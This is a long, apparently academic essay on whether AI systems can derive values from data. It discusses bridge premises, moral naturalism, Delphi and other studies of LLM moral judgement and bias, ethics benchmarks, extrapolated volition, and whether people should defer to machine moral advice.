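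Using a single score also assumes that goods such as health, freedom and friendship can be measured on one scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a person who can stay in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option and still not regard them as equally good. Philosophers test for this by imagining that the secure country also offers a slightly bigger flat. If the options had been exactly equal, the person would now prefer the secure country. If the person is still torn, no pair of numbers can represent their view, because raising one of two equal numbers makes it the larger.

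Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, takes a strong version of this idea from the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin. On this view, basic values such as liberty, equality and mercy often have no common measure, and more information would not supply one, because there is no correct weighting to discover. This is hard to confirm from behaviour. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, cites two decision experiments in which about half the participants made choices that did not fit standard models of rational preference. But people who were merely unsure which option they preferred might also have made such choices.

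Even if Berlin was right, people still manage to choose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score can work well for buying groceries or planning a journey, where people readily trade quality against cost. For harder decisions, a system can keep several scores and discard an option only if another beats it on every score. With separate scores for Hillside and Riverside, B drops out because C is better for both neighbourhoods. If the council rules out C, A and B both remain. Spizzirri objects that the system still has to act, so it must weight the scores, pick arbitrarily, or ask a person.

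### Goodness as a natural property

Moral naturalists hold that moral facts are natural facts, which people can investigate much as they investigate the rest of nature. They have a good answer to Moore. Before modern chemistry, someone could know the word "water" well and still wonder whether water was a compound. The question was open even though water is H2O. Chemists had to discover this by experiment, because thinking about the meaning of "water" would not have revealed it. Perhaps researchers could discover in a similar way that goodness is some natural property.

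Such an inquiry would start from what people already believe about goodness, for instance that cruelty is bad for its victims and that well-informed people tend to want what is good for them. Researchers would look for a natural property that fits most of these beliefs and explains why people hold them. They would then test the theory's predictions about how people fare when they have more or less of that property. If the theory succeeded but clashed with a common belief, they might give up that belief, as people stopped believing that whales are fish.

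The philosopher Peter Railton worked out a version of this in 1986. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him feel worse. If he knew everything about his body and circumstances, he would want his actual, ignorant self to want clear fluids. On Railton's account, this makes clear fluids good for Lonnie, and what he would want with full knowledge depends on facts about his physiology that hold whether or not anyone knows them. The account also predicts that if Lonnie happens to drink clear fluids, he will probably feel better and may come to want them the next time.

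Railton extended the idea to moral rightness by asking what would be rational from a social point of view that counts everyone's interests equally. He thought this standard helps explain history, because societies that disregard the interests of some group tend to build up discontent and pressure for change. He accepted that his definitions would somewhat revise ordinary usage, but held that they would be justified by what they explained.

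The Cornell realists, including Richard Boyd, Nicholas Sturgeon and David Brink, think that naturalists need not translate moral terms into non-moral ones, just as biologists need not replace every biological word with a chemical one. Sturgeon argued that moral facts can explain other facts, and that the injustice of slavery, for example, helps explain why people came to oppose it. Boyd suggested that goodness is a cluster of things that meet important human needs, such as friendship, health and control over one's own life, together with whatever makes them support one another. If he is right, welfare surveys are fairly direct evidence about what is good.

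Cornell realists also have a reply to Hume. Physicists cannot deduce the existence of electrons from marks on a photographic plate without some physical theory, and they justify that theory by how well it fits everything else they know. Moral beliefs could play the role of that theory in moral inquiry. A bridge premise would then resemble a scientific hypothesis, which goes beyond the data but can still be well supported.

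The neuroscientist and author Sam Harris brought a simpler argument to a wide audience in *The Moral Landscape* (2010). Harris asked readers to imagine the worst possible misery for everyone. He argued that if anything is bad, this is, and that any change that relieves it is an improvement. Science can find out which changes would relieve it, he reasoned, because the answer depends on facts about minds and the world. Harris answered the objection that this merely assumes well-being matters by saying that every science depends on assumptions. Doctors assume that health is worth having, and physicists assume that people should respect evidence.

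The comparison with medicine is strong, and most people will grant Harris's premise about universal misery, but this does not help much with the council's decision. All three policies are far from universal misery, and two people who both want to avoid it can still disagree about whether to choose (9, 3) or (6, 5). Harris has defended a bridge premise quite well but has not shown how to do without one.

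Critics have a similar complaint about the more technical theories. Researchers who want to know what goodness is have to decide which beliefs about it to keep when they cannot keep them all. Someone who gives up the belief that lying wrongs people even when it makes them happier will identify rightness with a property that C has, while someone who keeps that belief will choose another property. Each can then predict perfectly which policies have the property they chose.

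The philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons sharpened this complaint in the early 1990s with a story about two planets. On one planet, people's use of the word "right" follows whichever acts have the best consequences, and on the other, a set of duties that sometimes forbid those acts. If "right" names whatever property governs its use, as "water" names whatever fills the lakes, then the two peoples mean different things by the word and have nothing to argue about. Yet if they met and discussed policy C, they would seem to disagree about what to do.

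A naturalist can answer that this reaction is only an intuition, or that further inquiry would show one of the planets to be mistaken about a property both are trying to describe. The second answer seems promising to the extent that moral disagreements depend on facts, as many do. It would be more convincing if naturalists could say what evidence would settle a dispute between people who already agreed on all the welfare scores. Spizzirri makes the related point that even if there are objective moral facts, a developer needs some way to tell whether a machine has tracked those facts or only the biases of the people it learned from. Moral realism turns the problem into one of estimating moral facts from behaviour, but does not make that estimation easier.

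### How AI researchers have handled the gap

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) argues that work on aligning AI with human values relies on unstated beliefs borrowed from economics. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a review of research on socially desirable AI behaviour, found that researchers often do not specify which normative concept they are using, or confuse it with the behaviour they want from the system. It recommends that they state their normative assumptions and keep them consistent from the data through to the evaluation.

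Kim and colleagues propose that ethical principles determine which facts matter to a decision, and that observation, including machine learning, establishes those facts. One of their principles is that people may act on a reason only if they could rationally believe that everyone with the same reason might act the same way without defeating that reason. They apply it to software that turns on an ambulance's siren and lights for every trip, emergency or not, to arrive sooner. If all ambulances did this, other drivers might start to ignore the sirens, which would then save no time. Whether drivers would react that way is an empirical question, and if they would, the software's policy is wrong.

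Policy C probably fails the same test. The council lies because residents will believe it and feel better. If every public body lied whenever a lie would raise welfare, residents would eventually stop believing them, and the lies would no longer make them feel better. Data about trust in government would help settle this, but only because the principle makes it relevant.

Under Kim and colleagues' scheme, a system maximises total welfare only among the actions that pass its other ethical tests. With C ruled out, it would choose A, which has a higher total than B. They use the total because it simplifies the exposition and seems close enough for many practical purposes. In a footnote, they mention that one could instead maximise the welfare of the worst off, as Rawls proposed. That rule selects B, so the outcome for Hillside and Riverside depends on which rule the system follows.

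They also consider adding a general premise that machines ought to have our values, whatever those are. A system could then draw conclusions about what to do from data about people, but they object that the original problem returns "at a deeper level", because the premise itself needs justification. Their own principles need justification too. They derive these from the idea that a reason which justifies an action for one person must justify it for anyone in the same position. This idea has a long history in Kantian ethics and is more than a guess, but it is still contested, and they do not set out to defend it in detail.

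According to Spizzirri, every method of this kind moves the gap without closing it. A developer may assume that people have a utility function, a single scale on which they rank all outcomes, and use data to estimate it. The data can improve the estimate but cannot show that human values fit on a single scale, and if Berlin is right, those values don't. Written principles have a similar weakness. A chatbot told to be helpful and harmless still has to decide which value should prevail each time the two conflict.

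The alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell are more optimistic. In 2024, they argued that the brain's reward signals connect "is" and "ought", because a reward signal is a physical event that the brain treats as evidence about value. On their account, people are often uncertain about their own values and learn about them partly from reward, much as they learn about objects from light reaching their eyes. For example, a man who tries choral singing for the first time and unexpectedly loves it has learned something about what he values.

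This is a plausible account of how people form many of their beliefs about value. It explains why someone can be surprised by what they enjoy, and why experience can correct their plans. It does not show that the brain is right to treat every reward as evidence of something worth having. Most people would make an exception for heroin, which requires a standard other than reward. The account is also more useful for judging what is good for one person than for choosing between people. Reward signals in Hillside and Riverside might help explain the scores in the table, but they would not show how many points in Hillside are worth one in Riverside.

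Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that preferences are the wrong thing to aim at. A preference records only that someone ranks one option above another. It leaves out the reasons, which makes it hard for a system to predict what the person would want in a new situation. Philosophers distinguish thin concepts, such as "good" and "better", from thick ones, such as "honest" and "cruel", which describe an act as well as judging it. A council that learns only that residents rank B above C cannot tell whether they object to the lie or dislike the taste of the tonic. A tastier tonic would satisfy only the residents who dislike the taste.

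They suggest modelling human decisions in stages. People first evaluate the options by several separate standards, such as total welfare, the position of the worst off and honesty, then weigh these standards against each other as far as they can, which may leave some options unranked, and finally decide. A system built on this model could show the council where its values conflict, which a single score would hide.

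The larger proposal is to align each AI system with standards suited to its social role, negotiated by the people it affects. A shopping assistant and an adviser to a council would follow different rules. This has clear advantages over adding up everybody's preferences, some of which may be malicious or adapted to hardship. But it also needs bridge premises about who counts as affected and what makes an agreement fair. If Hillside has better lawyers, Riverside may agree to a rule that suits Hillside. Li raises a similar concern that groups without the time or institutions to take part may end up with standards that reflect everyone else's values.

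### Whether a bridge premise is a defect

All of these methods rely on a value premise. This is not a serious criticism, because other applied sciences do too, and nobody thinks that makes medicine or engineering unscientific. A trial can show that an antibiotic cures nine patients in ten, but a doctor who recommends it also assumes that recovery is worth the side effects. An engineer who decides how strong to make a footbridge has to balance safety against cost and assume what risk of collapse is acceptable.

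In these cases, though, people mostly agree about the premise, and a patient who disagrees can refuse the drug. The council's choice of w is more controversial, and no resident can opt out of it. An AI system that printed "A is best" would present a moral judgement as though it were a measurement. It could instead report that A has the larger total, that B is better for Riverside, and that B has the larger weighted total if a point in Riverside counts more than one and a half times as much as a point in Hillside. Spizzirri is right that this only moves the gap, but residents could then see the one-and-a-half threshold and argue about it.

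Premises also need revising, partly because AI systems change the situations those premises apply to. In Spizzirri's example, developers may train an assistant to get a user's consent before it does anything important. Years later, the user may trust the assistant so much that they approve things they would once have refused, and their consent no longer protects them as the developers intended. For this reason, Spizzirri thinks the danger lies in value specifications that nobody can change in response to their effects, while accepting that every form of government and every human mind relies on specifications of some kind.

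Spizzirri goes further and argues that regular retraining is not enough, because the system still pursues a fixed target between updates. Spizzirri instead proposes a system whose values develop continuously through its dealings with people, but acknowledges that whether anyone can build one is an open question. Such a system might also revise its understanding of consent for the worse, or in a direction that happens to make its work easier. A fixed premise that a council reviews every year is cruder, but residents at least know what it is and who can change it.

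Data remain useful even when people disagree about the premise. They can show that a feared consequence does not occur, or that a premise has effects its supporters never wanted. Sometimes they can remove the conflict. If a trial found that the tonic worked just as well when labelled "coloured water", the council could have the benefits of C without lying.

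## Learning moral judgement from human verdicts

Welfare scores could not show whether the town council may lie about its tonic, but a developer could ask people. The developer would collect verdicts on many cases, train a model to predict them, and test it on cases left out of its training. Suppose most people say that the council must not sell coloured water as a drug, and that a doctor must not secretly prescribe sugar pills. A model trained on many such verdicts might correctly predict that people would also object to a school that invents good exam results to cheer up its pupils, even though nobody gave it a rule against kind lies.

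Verdicts, unlike welfare scores, reflect a standard that people have already applied to the facts. But a system that acts on its predictions of those verdicts still relies on the premise that whatever these people call wrong is wrong, or close enough.

### What Delphi learned from 1.7 million judgements

The best-known system of this kind is Delphi, which Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. They combined four existing datasets into a "Norm Bank" of 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations, made mainly by educated white crowdworkers in the United States, and trained a language model on it. Given a short description of an act, Delphi classes it as good, bad or a matter of discretion, and adds a phrase such as "it's rude".

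In 1951 Rawls proposed presenting many cases to many people and looking for the patterns behind their judgements, but nobody could then do it on this scale. Jiang and colleagues preferred this approach to writing rules, partly because rules conflict. For example, someone who lies to protect a loved one's feelings breaks one rule to keep another. Learning from other people's verdicts also lets researchers rely less on their own, although Jiang and colleagues accept that they made some value-laden choices.

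On unseen cases from the Norm Bank, Delphi's answers matched crowdworkers' judgements 92.8 percent of the time. Its answers also varied with context. For killing a bear it answered "it's wrong", for killing a bear to save a child "it's okay", and for killing a bear to please a child "it's wrong". In a test of 259 situations with added details, its verdicts always shifted in the same direction as people's.

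General-purpose models did worse, at 60.2 percent for GPT-3 and 79.5 percent for GPT-4. But Delphi was trained on a huge number of cases in the same format, and GPT-3 scored 82.8 percent when given a few examples. The comparison also stops at GPT-4, from 2023, so it doesn't show that a specialised system would still beat the general models of 2026. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a test of GPT-4o and an older model. Their predictions correlated highly with the average ratings that 940 people gave to 60 situations, but differed clearly from those ratings in 52. Both can be true because a model that judged everything a little too harshly would rank the situations correctly but get every rating wrong.

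Delphi's failures came partly from the people whose judgements it learned from. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups into statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3 percent of them, and with about 6 percent of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When they reworded the statements to say that people *should* have these rights, the overall rate of disagreement fell to 0.2 percent. Delphi had apparently learned both how society treats poor people and how people think it should treat them. It also classed eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there find it offensive.

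Delphi also made mistakes that few people would make. It had trouble with odd trade-offs, such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs. The Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi called it okay to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children, but wasteful to spend $15 billion. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), an early reply to the project, objects that the data mix moral judgements with other kinds. Delphi answered "it's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is medical advice, and "you shouldn't" to drinking coffee as a Mormon, which is a rule of one church. Jiang and colleagues included such cases deliberately, citing psychologists who find no coherent line between moral and social norms.

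The researchers tried two repairs to Delphi. First, they collected queries from its public website, many about race, gender and other identities, had people correct the answers, and retrained the system. This roughly halved its disagreement with the human-rights statements. Second, they added ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill", and a program that looks for the most consistent set of judgements about a case. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percent on hard, morally charged questions and fell by 2 percent on ordinary ones. Both repairs are sensible, but for each the researchers had first decided where the crowd's verdicts needed correcting, using a standard that came from outside those verdicts.

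A developer must also choose whose verdicts to collect. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025) discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist how to weigh four duties, including respect for a patient's autonomy. Because it needed one definite answer for each training case, it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. Delphi learned from far more people, but it still gives a single answer to each question, with no sign of how many of those people would have objected.

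### Advice that people rate above a human's

Chatbots give reasons as well as verdicts, and people often like their reasons. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or was not wrong. GPT-4 had written one passage in each pair, and the other was among the best answers from 68 undergraduates on an introductory philosophy course. Before learning that a machine was involved, participants rated GPT-4's passages higher on seven of ten qualities, including fairness and trustworthiness but not compassion. After they were told that a machine had written one passage in each pair, 80 percent identified the machine's passage more than half the time. Many mentioned its word choice and length, and a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived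 Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the high ratings to style.

In work published in 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o with someone harder to match than undergraduates, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* advice column *The Ethicist*. According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, 900 people recruited online rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. The Decoder adds that the test covered 50 dilemmas and that raters saw no significant difference in nuance.

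GPT-4o may have seen some of those columns during training. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, avoided this by using 20 dilemmas that appeared after GPT-4's release. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, to match his style. Participants who didn't know who had written each answer chose GPT-4's 57 percent of the time. A panel of academics and clergy chose GPT-4's 55.5 percent of the time, but was too small to rule out chance.

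In their main study of 642 people, 72.6 percent said before seeing any advice that they would rather have it from a human expert. Among those who read both answers with the sources labelled, 53.2 percent preferred the human's, compared with 46.3 percent without labels. *A moral Turing test* (2026), which used the much older GPT-3.5, likewise found that people agreed more with justifications they believed a human had written, regardless of who had actually written them.

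The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that someone reading quickly might have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah had thought about long and earnestly. Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* similarly says that people do not always recognise good advice. Christian Terwiesch, one of the researchers behind the 57 percent figure, acknowledged that a persuasive adviser can convince people that its ethical advice is good.

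Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, tried to assess more than the verdict. They asked six models and a group of lay people to pick out the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and list what other information they would need. Nearly 600 raters then compared the answers in pairs. On 12 cases from published research, every model did at least as well as the lay people on every question. GPT-4o had the largest lead at picking out relevant features, equivalent to beating the human answer about 58 percent of the time.

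The researchers then wrote 12 new cases that left out morally loaded language and included irrelevant details. On these, three of the six models did significantly worse than lay people at noticing what mattered, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers would have won only about 41 percent of comparisons. Real problems look more like these cases. A woman who asks whether to sell her mother's house may mention the roof, the estate agent and, in passing, that her mother keeps asking when she can go home. An adviser who misses that remark can reason well about the sale without considering whether the mother could go home. But Kilov and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may notice more.

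In the same experiment, raters scored professional philosophers no higher than lay people. Training in moral philosophy may not help with everyday dilemmas. Or it may help and the raters could not tell, in which case their ratings of the models are not very reliable either.

### Predicting, persuading and being right

A system might predict that 80 percent of residents will object to the council's tonic, and it might write a defence of the tonic that most of them find convincing, but neither would show whether selling it is wrong. Delphi's accuracy is evidence of the first ability, and the comparisons with Appiah are mostly evidence of the second. Kilov and colleagues compare moral prediction with arithmetic. A program that perfectly predicted people's answers to sums would not be considered good at mathematics, because it would reproduce their mistakes, including the common belief that division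 always makes numbers smaller.

Researchers can sometimes show that a system is wrong without knowing the right answer, but showing that it is right is harder. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. In other moral dilemmas, they showed a stronger omission bias than people did, meaning a tendency to judge a harmful action as worse than an equally harmful failure to act.

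A second study, with 490 people, confirmed this and found that all the models except GPT-4o also leaned towards answering "no", however the question was worded. If a man asked such a model whether he should report a colleague's false expenses, it might say no, and it might also say no if he asked whether he should keep quiet about them. At least one of those answers must be bad advice, whichever moral theory is right. Omission bias is less clearly a mistake, because some philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it.

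*OMIT the Action* (2026) points out that the evidence for this bias came from only 13 pairs of cases and a few families of models. It extends the test to models from more companies and to conflicts between five moral philosophies. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral choices could change when the researchers merely relabelled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Such a model is an unreliable adviser, and the layout of the questions may have produced some of the biases that other researchers have reported.

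Models can also exaggerate human preferences. The Moral Machine, an online game, asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2025), most GPT-4o models favoured people who were obeying the law about twice as strongly as human players did, and favoured pedestrians over passengers at least five times as strongly. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) reports that the gender of the people in a case often affects models' judgements, but to a degree that varies widely between models. This may be because the models amplify an intuition in their training data, though the study could not confirm it.

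A model's moral judgements can also change from one version to the next. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025) found that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas had become more utilitarian. Whether that was an improvement depends on whether utilitarianism is right. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared the instant answers of five leading models with their answers after extended reasoning, and drew conclusions only about what the models do.

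### Whether anyone can score a system's ethics

LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, argue that no benchmark can measure how ethical a system is. A benchmark is a set of test cases plus a rule for scoring the answers, so it needs correct answers. Researchers often use moral dilemmas as test cases, such as the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. These dilemmas have no agreed right answer. Philosophers design them to bring out conflicts between theories and intuitions.

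One could score a system by how often it agrees with the majority, using data such as the Moral Machine's. LaCroix and Luccioni reply that this measures agreement with a group of people, and that treating the score as a measure of ethics jumps from "is" to "ought". They also worry that companies would misuse such scores. A carmaker could advertise its car as more ethical than a rival's because it scored well on a survey of game players. It would also have a commercial reason to prefer whatever standard protects the passenger, who buys the car.

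LaCroix and Luccioni's deeper objection is that a benchmark for ethics assumes moral realism, the view that there are moral facts for an answer to match. Some philosophers think that moral claims express attitudes and are neither true nor false, and others think that they are all false. LaCroix and Luccioni argue that developers are not entitled to assume realism, though they do not claim that it is mistaken. They add that even if there are moral facts, a benchmark would fail because no test set can cover the world's endless rare situations.

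Their argument depends heavily on that last point, since without it a realist could reject their conclusion. I think the point proves too much, because no driving test covers every road, yet we still learn something when a candidate fails to stop at a red light. Rare cases are a good reason to distrust a high score, especially when mistakes can kill people, but a test that misses them can still measure something.

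This suggests a more modest use of benchmarks, which is to check systems against settled cases. Jiang and colleagues' human-rights test does this. They assumed that every group has every right in the Declaration and counted any disagreement as evidence of bias. Few people would object to that assumption, and it does not require deciding whether moral facts exist. A system has failed if its output denies that homeless people have a right to own property, and its developer should want to know. The tests for a bias towards "no" are similar, because they assume only that an adviser's answers should be consistent.

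LaCroix and Luccioni could correctly answer that the test measures agreement with the Universal Declaration. They recommend that developers ask which values a system follows, and whose they are, instead of how ethical it is. A human-rights test makes both explicit, so the two sides may not disagree much in practice. But the anchors cannot certify a system's answers to disputed questions. Two systems could agree that slavery and torture are wrong and still disagree about the tonic, and passing the easy cases would give no reason to prefer either.

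### What people would judge if they knew more

Verdicts collected today reflect the ignorance and prejudice of the people who give them. A system trained on verdicts from ancient Athens would probably have learned that slavery was acceptable. In *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, Arvan warns that machines which learn morality from human behaviour may reproduce and magnify our failings. A more ambitious proposal is therefore to learn what people *would* judge if they were better informed and had reflected more.

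Philosophers had versions of this idea long before anyone thought of building it. According to Roderick Firth's 1952 ideal-observer theory, an act is right if an imaginary observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine how everyone involved feels, and is impartial and consistent. Railton's account of Lonnie, who would want clear fluids if he knew he was dehydrated, applies a similar idea to what is good for one person.

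In reflective equilibrium, the method Rawls adopted later, ordinary people compare their verdicts on cases with general principles and revise whichever seems less secure, until the two fit together. Someone who condemns the lie about the tonic but happily lies to a friend about a surprise party has to find a principle that separates the two lies, or change one of the verdicts. Jiang and colleagues describe this as working "from both ends", and their version of Delphi with Gert's rules is a first step towards it. But the rules in that system stay fixed, while a person could decide that a rule was wrong.

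Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed idealised judgement as a goal for a very powerful AI. In one example, Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who wants to help Fred should give him box B. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI do something similar for humanity. It would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would then act where those predicted wishes agreed.

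Much of this is empirical. Suppose that 55 residents in 100 approve of the tonic and 45 object. Twenty of those who approve do so only because they think nobody will find out, and would object if they knew how often such secrets leak. Fifteen of those who object believe that the tonic contains a harmful drug, and would approve if they knew it was water. A system that predicted these changes correctly would predict that an informed town would split evenly. Correcting 35 people's mistakes is worth doing, but it would not settle whether the council may sell the tonic.

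To go further, the designers must decide which other changes count as improvements. More residents might accept a useful lie if they became more detached, and fewer might if they became more sensitive to being deceived. Yudkowsky proposes using the changes that people themselves would want, but people can have bad ideals. For example, the designers should perhaps not extrapolate a man's wish to be less troubled by other people's suffering. The order in which people learn things may also affect what they end up believing, so the designers would have to choose an order or combine the results of different ones.

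They must also choose whose views to include. Yudkowsky wanted to start from everyone now alive. This is fairer than starting from the programmers, but it leaves out animals and future generations unless living people turn out to care about them.

Idealised people may still disagree, and someone has to decide what happens then. The philosopher Richard Brandt raised this problem for Firth in the 1950s, since two observers might know all the same facts and react differently. Yudkowsky's system would act only where there was enough agreement, and would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. This is a cautious rule for a machine with enormous power, but it is also a bridge premise, and a deliberate version of the preference for inaction that Cheung and colleagues found in chatbots. Residents who would have slept better with the tonic are worse off if nothing changes.

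Supporters know that the proposal contains value choices but think the alternatives contain worse ones. A written list of values, or a model of today's verdicts, locks in the opinions of one group at one time, while an extrapolation leaves room for moral growth. Because the programmers' views count for no more than anyone else's, rival groups also have less reason to fight over who builds the system. Its designers don't need to settle every detail in advance, because the system can take account of how people would want the extrapolation to work. They still need a starting procedure, but a mistake in it might be correctable, unlike a mistake in a fixed rule.

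Delphi's better answers about how people should be treated are slight evidence that human data contain the material for such corrections. Arvan is hopeful for a different reason. People work out how to apply moral principles by imagining possible pasts and futures and renegotiating with each other, and Arvan thinks a machine that used a similar process could do this more reliably than we do, by our own standards.

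The main practical weakness is that nobody can check the answer. Jiang and colleagues could compare Delphi's predictions with real people's verdicts, but no one has the verdicts of a wiser humanity. Developers could test shorter steps by predicting how residents will judge the tonic after a week of reading and argument, then comparing the prediction with what the residents decide. Success would justify some confidence in predictions about a month or a year. But such tests give the least support to predictions that depart a long way from what people now think, and those are the most valuable, as a prediction about slavery would have been in Athens.

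## What a person gives up by deferring to a machine that is usually right

Suppose developers had solved the problem of checking a machine's judgements, and many years of use had shown that it judges moral and personal questions better than most of its users. One user is thinking of moving her 82-year-old father to a care home. He has early dementia, lives alone and has fallen twice this winter, but he wants to stay in his own house. The machine judges that moving him now would be wrong. She can look into the reasons and make up her own mind, or she can defer, which means adopting the judgement because the machine made it, without weighing the reasons herself.

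### The case for deferring

Suppose she answers 7 in 10 yes-or-no questions of this kind correctly and the machine answers 9 in 10 correctly. Over 100 decisions, she would make 30 mistakes alone and 10 by deferring. Many of the extra 20 mistakes would hurt other people, starting with her father, so he bears much of the risk if she insists on deciding for herself.

In *Moral Deference*, the philosopher David Enoch defends deference by arguing, roughly, that people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, at least when other things are equal. Deferring to somebody who is more likely to be right can therefore be admirable, and is sometimes morally required. The argument does not depend on the expert being human.

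The objection that there are no moral experts is both mistaken and confused, according to *A plea for moral deference*. Even Alison Hills, probably the best-known critic of moral deference, gives the objection little weight. In *Moral Testimony* (2013), she points out that we need only an adviser with the experience and judgement to be right about the question at hand, not about every moral question. She also discusses Peter, a character invented by the philosopher Karen Jones. Peter sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising all but the most blatant cases. When women he knows tell him that a man is sexist, he should believe them, even if he can't see why.

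*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) describes people as poor information processors, moral judges and moral agents. Someone who cares about the environment may throw a cup in the wrong bin because they don't know what it is made of. Someone committed to equality may make a judgement distorted by racial bias. And people who have judged correctly still act badly when they are tired, hungry or weak-willed. We already defer to doctors because they know more than we do, and a machine could make up for all these failings at once. Cosmos Institute's essay *The Artificial Spectator* rejects deference to AI, but concedes that if machines did handle such problems better, refusing to defer would start to look like negligence.

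Enoch's duty applies when all other things are equal. Critics of deference think that they are not, because the person who defers loses something.

### Knowing that an act is wrong without seeing why

In Hills's standard example, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but has recently realised that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Many philosophers find this odd, though nobody would object if she took her friend's word on whether animals can suffer.

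On Hills's account, Eleanor may know that eating meat is wrong, but she lacks moral understanding, which is a set of abilities. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of it, explain it in their own words, and reason from the explanation to the verdict and back. They can also do this in similar but not identical cases. Suppose the reason against moving the father is that he understands the danger of falling and mostly bears it himself. A month later, he wants to go on driving. If his daughter had only accepted the verdict, she would have to ask again, but if she had grasped the reason, she would see that this case is different because his driving endangers other people.

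As long as the machine is always available, the daughter can ask it again, so her lack of understanding need not lead to mistakes. The machine could also explain its answers. Hills thinks that telling people things rarely gives them understanding, much as nobody learns to swim from a description, but *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can do so when the exchange is cooperative and not mainly deferential. The blog post *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) argues that even if relying on someone's word is less than ideal, we wouldn't necessarily understand any more by ignoring it. The daughter, for example, would learn nothing about her father by refusing to hear the machine's answer.

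The philosopher Paulina Sliwa doubts that there is anything wrong with deferring. As Hills recounts her argument, some of the standard examples involve people who don't know basic moral truths, such as that it is right to help the needy. Their ignorance is troubling, but asking someone is a good way to end it.

Hills concedes much to such replies. A temperate person would stop at one glass of wine, but someone who can't stop at one shouldn't drink any. In the same way, some people should practise making moral judgements, and others should find someone to tell them what to do. A fully virtuous person would therefore rarely defer, but deferring can be the right choice for the rest of us.

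### Acting for one's own reasons

Immanuel Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give their customers the right change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. Only the first shopkeeper's action has moral worth. Hills adds a third, who gives the right change only because somebody said it was right. This shopkeeper may mean well, but is responding to what somebody said and not to whatever makes honesty right.

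Julia Markovits, another philosopher, thinks that an action based on someone else's word can have moral worth. A patient who takes a medicine because a doctor recommended it has a good reason to take it, even without knowing how it works. Hills answers that the doctor responds to the drug's effects, while the patient responds only to the doctor. That difference is real, but it doesn't seem like a fault in the patient.

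Howell (2014) argues in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* that the loss is to a person's character. Virtue requires feelings, motives and beliefs that fit together, and a verdict taken on trust may not fit with the rest of what a person feels and believes. The daughter might keep her father at home as instructed and feel only irritation. Enoch likewise attributes our unease about deference to the emotions that go with moral judgements, which are directed at particular good and bad things and not at rightness in general. The father would presumably prefer his daughter to be moved by how much the house means to him than by a reliable report that letting him stay is right.

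Hills replies to Howell that people's own intuitions can be just as isolated from their feelings as judgements they accept on trust, and that accepting a true judgement this way may be the first step towards feeling as they should. Howell claims only that not deferring has some value, which the risk of doing something wrong might almost always outweigh.

### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose the father stays at home, falls again and spends a night on the kitchen floor. His son asks his sister why she left their father at home. She can truthfully say that the machine advised it and is right nine times in ten. This explains why she trusted the machine, but not why leaving him at home was reasonable. A doctor who had given the same advice could explain it, apologise for it and, if it was careless, lose the right to practise.

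In *Against Moral Deference*, an essay in an undergraduate philosophy journal, Yang (2026) uses Aristotle's account of responsibility to argue that a machine could never take the doctor's place. On that account, people are responsible for what they do voluntarily and knowingly. Yang thinks an advanced machine might one day act voluntarily, because it could deliberate and choose between means. But it would lack the relevant knowledge, because seeing what matters morally depends partly on being able to feel emotions such as fear, pity and shame. Yang concludes, optimistically, that since machines can't bear responsibility, people can't hand their moral judgement over to them and so have a reason to stay involved.

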